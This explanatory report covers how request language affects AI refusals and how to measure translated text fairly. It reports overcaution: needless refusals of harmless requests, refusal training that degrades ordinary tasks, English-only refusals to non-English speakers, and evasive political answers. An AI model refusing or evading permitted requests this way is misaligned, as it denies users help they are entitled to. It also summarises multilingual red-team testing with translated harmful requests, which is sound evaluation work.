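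The models refused 3.1% of this group in English. In Swahili, the odds of a refusal were 1.68 times the average for the eight languages, which would raise a 3% refusal rate to about 5%. Part of the increase may be due to poor Swahili, because the study counts a reply that fails to engage as a refusal.

The models' poor Swahili is unlikely to be the full explanation. Swahili had the fewest refusals in a separate group of requests that a cautious assistant might decline, such as dark fiction, and confused replies would have raised the count there too. The models may be worse at telling harmless requests from doubtful ones in Swahili, which would lead them to refuse more harmless requests and fewer doubtful ones.

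Averaged across models, the refusal rates for each type of request were within five percentage points of each other in all eight languages. Individual models varied more, but they refused more in different languages, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average. Chance alone would produce some gap between the languages in which a model refuses most and least, so Martorell and colleagues shuffled the language labels to estimate the size of that gap. The real gap, measured in odds, was 1.5 to 2 times as large.

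When the researchers weighted the models by their use on one platform, requests to take power from someone else were refused more often in Hindi and French than in English. Most of this difference came from one popular model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

### What causes the missed refusals

When a model fails to refuse a request in Javanese, it may have misunderstood the request, the test's translation may have been bad, or the model's safety training may not have carried over to Javanese. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 requests from the MultiJail collection, each in ten languages. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every request ten times.

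The researchers adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. They model the probability of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability and α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. The table explains the other terms, with invented values for one model and one request.

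| Term | Meaning | English | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model replies in general | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| δ | How much safer the model is in this language | 0 | −0.3 |
| β | How hard it is to reply safely to this request in English | 0 | 0 |
| γ | How much harder this language makes every request | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language in particular | 0 | 0.5 |

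If α is 1, the probability of a safe reply is σ(2.0), or 88%, in English and σ(1.0), or 73%, in Javanese. Half of the fall from 2.0 to 1.0 comes from τ, so that request would be the first thing to check. To distinguish γ from τ, the researchers chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language and used them as fixed points.

Misunderstanding the language had little effect on the rate of harmful answers. The researchers checked only Grok's replies for it, since no other model family showed signs of it. A program flagged possible misunderstanding in 2.2% of the replies in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili. Removing those replies changed the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point. The program also flagged 0.6% of the English replies, so some of the 2.2% were probably false alarms.

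This is far below the 20% of replies labeled off-target in *TukaBench*, but the languages, models and judges were different, and *TukaBench*'s label also includes evasive replies.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it mattered more in a few extreme cases. In Bengali, for example, a request about how to hot-wire a car was mistranslated as one about how to warm it up, so a model that answered the harmless question appeared to fail. Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, but this sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

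GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek models were slightly safer outside English. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. All the models received the same translations, so bad translations alone cannot explain why some models were safer outside English and others less safe. The most likely reason is differences in safety training, though Zhang and colleagues did not examine how the companies had trained their models.

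Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. Many of these were the same model at different settings. When the researchers counted each model once, six of 16 were least safe in English, which still shows that models are not always safest in English. The models were mostly small, and all are older than the best models at the end of 2026.

The study measured only missed refusals, and its scoring could reward needless ones. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. In one, the writer asks how to stop criminals from using their credit card details, and a model that refuses to help gets the top score for safety.

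### Teaching a model to refuse in several languages

Safety training in one language can reduce missed refusals in others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how far this effect spreads across 12 European languages. They took two versions of Llama 3.1 that others had altered to rarely refuse, and trained them to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer for each harmful request.

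The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the 12 languages. The last column shows how often the smaller model replied in the user's language.

| Training languages | Training examples | Harmful answers, 8B | Harmful answers, 70B | User's language, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 91% |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 69% |
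| Six widely used languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 82% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 71% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 68% |

Training in English alone removed most of the harmful answers, so refusals transfer between languages. The transfer was incomplete for the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. Training in all 12 languages reduced these figures to 1.5% and 0.7%.

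Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in all the languages worked best for both models, but their figures show this only for the larger one. The larger model's improvement might also come from the amount of training, because the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples as the English set. A fair comparison would use the same total number of examples in each set.

The researchers also trained the smaller model in one language at a time, with equal numbers of examples. For seven of the other 11 languages, training in English reduced harmful answers more than training in the test language. For instance, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the Latvian requests after English training, compared with 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred badly to English, where the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of requests. Training transferred better between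 related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

### Refusals in the wrong language

The smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language. After training in English, it answered 23% of Slovak requests in Slovak. Including the user's language in the training did not reliably prevent this. After training in all 12 languages, it answered 22% of French requests in French, and after training only in German, it answered 17% of German requests in German. The larger model replied in the user's language almost every time.

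OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b behaves similarly without this training. It gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the requests in any language, but its refusals were almost always the same short sentence in English. Some of the test requests concern suicide and self-harm, and a Slovak speaker who needs help and can't read English would get no usable explanation or advice from such a reply.

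Refusal training may also have caused needless refusals, which the researchers did not count. Every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, so the models got no practice from it in accepting harmless requests. The researchers asked the trained models to do ordinary tasks, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, and had an LLM judge score the results from 1 to 5. After training in all 12 languages, the larger model's average fluency score rose from 4.19 to 4.51, but its average score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.34 to 3.82. Well-written refusals to do these tasks would have this effect, although other mistakes could too.

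### Political questions

The language of a political question can affect how often a model refuses and how openly it does so. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examines replies to questions about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. No single explanation, such as censorship in the developer's own language, fits this pattern. The models tested are now old.

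The refusal count also included cases of ignorance, in which the model said that it did not know the person. Researchers could check for this by first asking, in the same language, where the politician was born. If the model answers correctly but will not discuss her record, ignorance of who she is does not explain the refusal.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) shows that counting only open refusals can miss much of the difference between languages. It compares requests about collective political action that differ only in whether they concern China, another country or an invented place. Models that did not help usually said so in English, but in Chinese they were much more likely to send the user to official channels or give a heavily qualified reply that avoided the request. These evasions made up 23% of the Chinese answers to political requests and 2% of the English ones.

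If a model openly refused 10% of the requests in each language, a test that counted only open refusals would show no difference between the languages. Counting its evasive replies as well, the model would have failed to help with 33% of the Chinese requests and 12% of the English ones. An evasive reply can also be worse for the user than an open refusal, because someone told to contact the authorities may not realize that the model has declined to help.

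## How a test can mistake its own error for a change of meaning

Miscounting refusals in one language is an example of a problem that can affect any comparison between languages. The researcher uses an instrument (a program, an LLM judge or a group of people) to score the text in each language. The comparison is fair only if the instrument has measurement equivalence, which means that texts with the same amount of a property get the same score on average, whichever language they are in.

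### A loss that never happened

Suppose a translator turns a large set of English letters into Japanese and keeps every hedge, so 60% of the letters are hedged in each language. A researcher counts the hedged letters with a detector that finds 90% of them in English but only 75% in Japanese. The detector also wrongly flags 5% of the unhedged letters in each language.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for what such a detector will report:

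p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

where θ is the true share of hedged texts, q₁ is the share of hedged texts that the detector finds (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of unhedged texts that it correctly passes over (its specificity, here 0.95).

| Out of 100 letters | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 60 | 60 |
| Hedged and found | 0.90 × 60 = 54 | 0.75 × 60 = 45 |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 |
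| Reported as hedged | 56 | 47 |

The researcher would conclude that the share of hedged letters fell from 56% to 47%, although the translator lost nothing. Testing more letters would make this false result more convincing. With 1,000 letters in each language, the gap would be about four times its standard error, so a significance test would all but rule out chance, but it would not detect the measurement error that caused the gap.

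The same detector can also hide a real loss of hedging. If 60% of a set of Japanese letters are hedged but only 50% of their English translations are, the detector reports hedging in 47% of the Japanese letters and 47.5% of the translations.

### Correcting the detector with native speakers' labels

To correct the figures, native speakers of each language label a random sample of the texts as hedged or not. The researcher compares their labels with the detector's to estimate q₁ and q₀, then solves the formula for θ:

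θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For English this gives 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60, and for Japanese 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60, so the false loss disappears. The correction dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The sample must include texts that the detector did not flag, or it won't show how many hedges the detector missed.

If the Japanese speakers' sample contains only 100 hedged letters, the 75% estimate of the detector's sensitivity could be off by eight or nine points either way. The corrected share could then be anywhere from about 54% to 68%, a range too wide to rule out a modest loss.

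A poor detector makes this much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a detector correctly flagged 30% of the hedged texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the denominator would be 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and a one-point error in the reported share would become a ten-point error in the corrected share.

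Reusing one set of labels to test several translation systems works only if the detector makes the same errors on every system's output. The detector may make fewer errors on a system that always writes *to omoimasu* than on one that varies its hedges. Labels from letters by Japanese writers may not suit translations either, because translated text tends to have its own style.

The correction also applies only to the whole set of letters, so it cannot identify which ones lost a hedge. It does not show how much doubt the remaining hedges convey to Japanese readers.

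### Problems with back-translation

Back-translation seems to avoid the problem because the researcher can score both texts in one language, but the result mixes the quality of the two translations. *M-GATE* (2026) acknowledges this limitation but uses back-translation because LLM judges can compare two English texts more reliably than they can assess text in many languages. A model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages, then translates them back in a separate request with no context. The judges compare the resulting English with the original.

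When a test translates text into another language and back, the errors of the two translations are often impossible to separate afterwards. If 100 hedged sentences come back with 72 hedges, the first translation may have lost all 28 of the missing ones, or the second may have, or each may have lost 15% of the hedges it received (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). A Japanese reader sees only the first translation, so she might be missing anywhere from none to 28 of the hedges.

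The return step can also repair an error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, describes early research in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was turned back into the original phrase. BLEU scores for the first translation in that research hardly correlated with scores for the round trip. Later studies that compared meaning instead of wording ranked whole systems well but were still weak at scoring single sentences.

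A test that translates text into another language and back may give literal translations an unfair advantage. *The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* (2025) describes models that favour literal consistency over deeper meaning when they translate Chinese into English and back. A model that translates *yoroshiku onegaishimasu* as "please take care of me" could get the original phrase back exactly, while the more natural "Nice to meet you" might return as a different greeting. The test would then give a higher score to the version that sounds odd in English.

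Translation can also change the instrument's accuracy. Chew, Weisman and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis*, used Google Translate to turn tweets in 16 languages into English and back. They scored the tweets with a program that counts positive and negative words. In 11 of the languages, its labels were more accurate for the back-translations than for the original tweets. Across all the tweets, accuracy was 65% in the original languages and 70% in English.

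A translated tweet cannot express the original's sentiment more faithfully than the original does, so the translated wording must have been easier for the program to classify. For example, Google Translate may have replaced slang with words in the program's dictionary. A researcher who compared labels before and after translation would count each corrected label as a change of sentiment.

Back-translation is more useful for choosing which translations a person should check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. A program ranked them by how much of the original wording was missing after translation back into Pali. The 600 translations ranked riskiest contained 139 of the 207 major errors (67%), but the other 461 had none. The sample deliberately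 included many risky passages, so these rates would probably differ in an ordinary collection.

*INVAR-Agri* also cites a study in which back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did. In another study, with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident in their translations without making the translations better.

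### Checking translated questions

A bad translation of a test question can look like a change in the model's opinion. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models explain their answers, checked for this. For each of Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, two bilingual people graded 50 machine-translated test items. The table applies their three grades to an invented political statement, "The council should probably ban cars from the centre."

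| Grade | Definition | Spanish example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | No change in meaning that matters for the task | *El ayuntamiento probablemente debería prohibir los coches en el centro.* |
| Minor shift | Small changes in wording or fluency that do not affect the correct answer | The same sentence with the more formal *automóviles* for "cars" |
| Major shift | Added, lost or changed information that could affect how someone understands the task | *El ayuntamiento debe prohibir los coches en el centro* ("must ban") |

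The share of preserved items was 92% in Chinese, 90% in Hindi and Arabic, and 86% in Bengali. Major shifts made up 4% of items in Bengali and 2% in each of the other languages.

These grades depend on the task. Dropping "probably" from a translation would hardly matter in a test of whether a model can identify the topic, but it could reverse the answer in a test of political opinions. Translations that score well in an audit for one test may therefore be unsuitable for another.

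An audit of 50 items also can't fix a larger test. One major shift in 50 items is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. Banerjee and colleagues removed the items whose correct answer had changed, but they could only remove those that someone had checked. If 20 items in a test of 1,000 were faulty, an audit of 50 would typically find one and leave 19 in place.

Statistics can help find the rest. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. They used item response theory, which Zhang and colleagues applied to refusals, to look for questions that became easier or harder in translation than the language alone would explain.

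On average, 48% of the mathematics questions checked and 32% of the knowledge questions had shifted significantly. In Swahili, 69% of the knowledge questions had shifted. For the shifted questions, the chance of a correct answer changed by an average of about 38 percentage points.

These figures do not show that half of the translations were wrong, because a question can also become harder when the models know less about its subject in that language. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might cope better. The method is most useful for deciding which questions a bilingual person should reread. Someone could adapt it for opinion questions by looking for statements on which many models change their answers in the same direction.

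Another check is to repeat the analysis without the doubtful items. Lai left out the debate motions whose translations had raised concerns, and the estimated gaps between languages changed by at most 0.0023. The gap between Chinese and English was about 0.05, so poor translations of the motions are unlikely to have caused it.

Even an accurate translation may not suit its new readers. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared translated American test questions with tests written locally in five Nordic and Baltic languages. How well the translated questions could replace the local ones depended on the content and on how much local knowledge the tests required. Likewise, a perfectly translated question about American gun law may measure a firm opinion when asked in English but little more than a guess when asked in Estonian.

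### Confident answers and LLM judges

Badly written test items led one team to a false finding about hedges, which it later corrected. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested whether LLM judges mark down correct answers that contain "I think" or "probably". Their test, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 factual questions, each written in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer in each language, and each answer has a confident and a hedged version, making 5,120 items.

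In a pilot with five questions, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 95% of the correct answers that were confident and 60% of those that were hedged. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the large apparent penalty for hedging could have come partly from the judge misreading them. They rewrote the sentence patterns and added automatic checks for missing text, duplicates and the wrong script.

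In the full test, the judge accepted 99.8% of the confident correct answers and 99.9% of the hedged ones. The pilot had only 20 correct answers of each kind, and the full test used many more questions, so better wording may not explain the whole change. Even so, a study that stopped at the pilot would have reported a bias that the larger test does not support. Most of the ten remaining errors also came from the test itself, which marked "Luna" as wrong when the correct answer was "Moon".

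The judge did favour confidence when it compared two answers. It received the question, a reference answer and the two answers in random order, and could choose the more correct one or declare a tie.

| Pair of answers | Chose the confident answer | Chose the hedged answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Confident and incorrect, hedged and correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

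The judge almost never preferred a wrong answer because it sounded confident, but when both answers were correct, it nearly always chose the confident one. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the confident answers may simply have looked more like the short reference answers. They tested only one judge, which is now old, and did not ask people to make the same choices.

In a translation test, a judge with this habit might choose "It was him" over "I think it was him" as the better version, even though the first has lost the hedge. Seeing the hedge in the original might prevent this, but this experiment did not test that. The pairwise certainty judge that Belem and colleagues used is less exposed to this problem because they asked it which text sounded surer, not which was better.

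LLM judges can also apply different standards in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models judge the same content in 25 languages. Agreement across languages was only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies of such judges, some of which had no human check. In one study of Indian languages, agreement between people and the judge averaged 0.49 when they compared two answers and 0.31 when they scored each answer alone. A researcher therefore needs human labels in every language tested.

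### Different answers on different runs

A model may give different answers to the same question asked twice. If a test includes each question only once per language, this variation can look like an effect of language. Suppose a model supports a policy in 90% of its English answers and 70% of its Swahili answers. An English answer and a Swahili answer will then disagree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), while two English answers will disagree 18% of the time and two Swahili answers 42%. The model usually supports the policy in both languages, but its answers vary more in Swahili.

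This pattern is common for factual questions. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked five models each question ten times per language. They estimate that for 90–95% of the questions, answers in the second language varied more but centred on the same answer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that an Indian sports organisation was founded in 1992 when asked in Hindi, while its answers in other languages were spread around that year. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, also found that answers vary significantly more between runs in languages with less training data.

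Making the model always choose its most probable next word does not solve the problem, because this can replace scattered errors with a consistent one. With that setting, Gemini gave 1986 every time as the organisation's founding year, while its ordinary answers averaged 1991.7.

Repeating each question works better. With 11 answers per language in the policy example, the majority would favour the policy almost every time in English and 92% of the time in Swahili, so the two majorities would disagree in only about 8% of tests. But someone who asks once in Swahili still has a 30% chance of getting an answer against it. Researchers should therefore report how often single answers disagree as well as whether the majorities do.

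Some differences between languages remain after repeated sampling. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, collected ten answers at each of two randomness settings and compared the distributions of answers in six languages. The average distance ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean, where 0 means identical distributions. Two batches of answers in the same language would also differ a little, so a researcher should use the distance between them as the baseline.

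Lai generated debates on ten of the motions three times. The gap between Chinese and English appeared every time, at 0.060, 0.043 and 0.054, but the gaps for individual motions changed a lot from run to run. So one run may be enough to find an average difference across many questions, but not to show which questions cause it.

### Raters who disagree about certainty

Human ratings vary too. In the study by Belem and colleagues, the people who compared texts for certainty had an agreement score of only 0.25. Suppose raters compare a set of letters with perfect translations and, through inconsistency alone, judge 15% of the translations more certain than the originals and 15% less certain. The distortion rate would be 30% even though nothing had changed, while the net shift would correctly be zero.

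Averaging several ratings of each text reduces this noise. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is about 0.25, five ratings give 0.63 and twelve give 0.80. But people may disagree because they really hear different amounts of doubt in the same sentence, so researchers should also report how much the ratings vary.

More ratings cannot make up for too few texts. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, re-examined a 2018 study that claimed a system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. For the sentences originally written in Chinese, the study had 828 ratings per system, but these covered only 92 different sentences. Graham and colleagues point out that a test this small may find no difference between a machine and a person because it lacks the statistical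 power to detect one.

### Building a sound test

The following design deals with each of these errors. It tests whether a model preserves doctors' degree of certainty when it translates their letters from Japanese into English.

1. **Collect 200 letters that Japanese doctors wrote in Japanese.** Letters that someone had translated from English would make the test too easy. When Graham and colleagues compared the two kinds of source text, systems nearly always scored higher on text that had been translated from the target language. The average difference ranged from 1.7 points out of 100 for Russian to English to 18 for English to Latvian. Letters written by a model would not be a good substitute, as *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text resembles translation, especially outside English. The cost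 is getting patients' consent and removing their personal details.

2. **Translate the letters into English only.** Without a return step, no second translation can hide or create a loss. The researchers give up the convenience of scoring everything in one language.

3. **Run the model three times on each letter.** This shows whether it drops a hedge regularly or only occasionally. The extra translations are cheap to produce but expensive to rate.

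4. **Pay two professional translators to translate the same letters.** Some changes may be hard to avoid between Japanese and English, and it would be unfair to blame the model for those. One translator is not enough, because people differ as well. In the data that Graham and colleagues re-examined, two sets of human translations of the same Chinese sentences scored 67.1 and 61.1.

5. **Ask Japanese speakers to rate the originals and English speakers to rate the translations.** A bilingual rater who had seen the original might read its certainty into the translation. Nobody should rate two versions of the same letter or know which ones came from the model. With 12 ratings each, the 200 originals and 1,000 translations would need 14,400 ratings.

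6. **Measure both the direction and the total amount of change.** The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference counts as a change. This step costs little, but it prevents opposite errors from cancelling out unnoticed.

7. **Test the effect on readers with a matched-guise experiment.** English-speaking patients would receive either the model's version of a letter or a professional's, assigned at random, and say what they would do next. This shows whether a measured change in certainty affects a decision. It needs new participants and several different letters, and if the effect were as small as the difference in Tang's study, about 150 people in each group.

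Using separate groups of raters brings back the problem of measurement equivalence, since Japanese and English speakers may use the rating scale differently. The professional translations solve much of this problem because the same English speakers rate both them and the model's translations. The difference between those two sets of ratings does not depend on how Japanese speakers use the scale.

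To compare either kind of translation with the originals, the researchers still need to link the two scales. They could have both groups rate a few sentences that contain explicit numbers, such as "There is a 70% chance that the wrist is broken." If the Japanese speakers rated all of these lower than the other group did, the researchers could adjust for the difference. This assumes that a 70% chance sounds equally certain in both languages, which may not be exactly true.

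The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Compared with the original | Professional translations | Model's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Surer | 16% | 31% |
| Less sure | 14% | 13% |
| Total changed | 30% | 44% |
| Net shift | +2 points | +18 points |

Without the professional translations for comparison, the researchers might blame the model for changing 44% of the letters. The professionals' rate of 30% suggests that much of this comes from the raters or from differences between the languages. Nearly all of the model's extra changes make the doctors sound surer, and a developer would need to fix that. With one translation per letter, McNemar's test could check whether this shift toward certainty is due to chance.

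A team with less money could collect three ratings per text instead of 12 and still use all 200 letters. This would do less harm to the estimate of the average shift, because errors in rating individual letters partly cancel out. But the total share of changed letters would become unreliable, since inconsistent ratings would make many faithful translations look changed.
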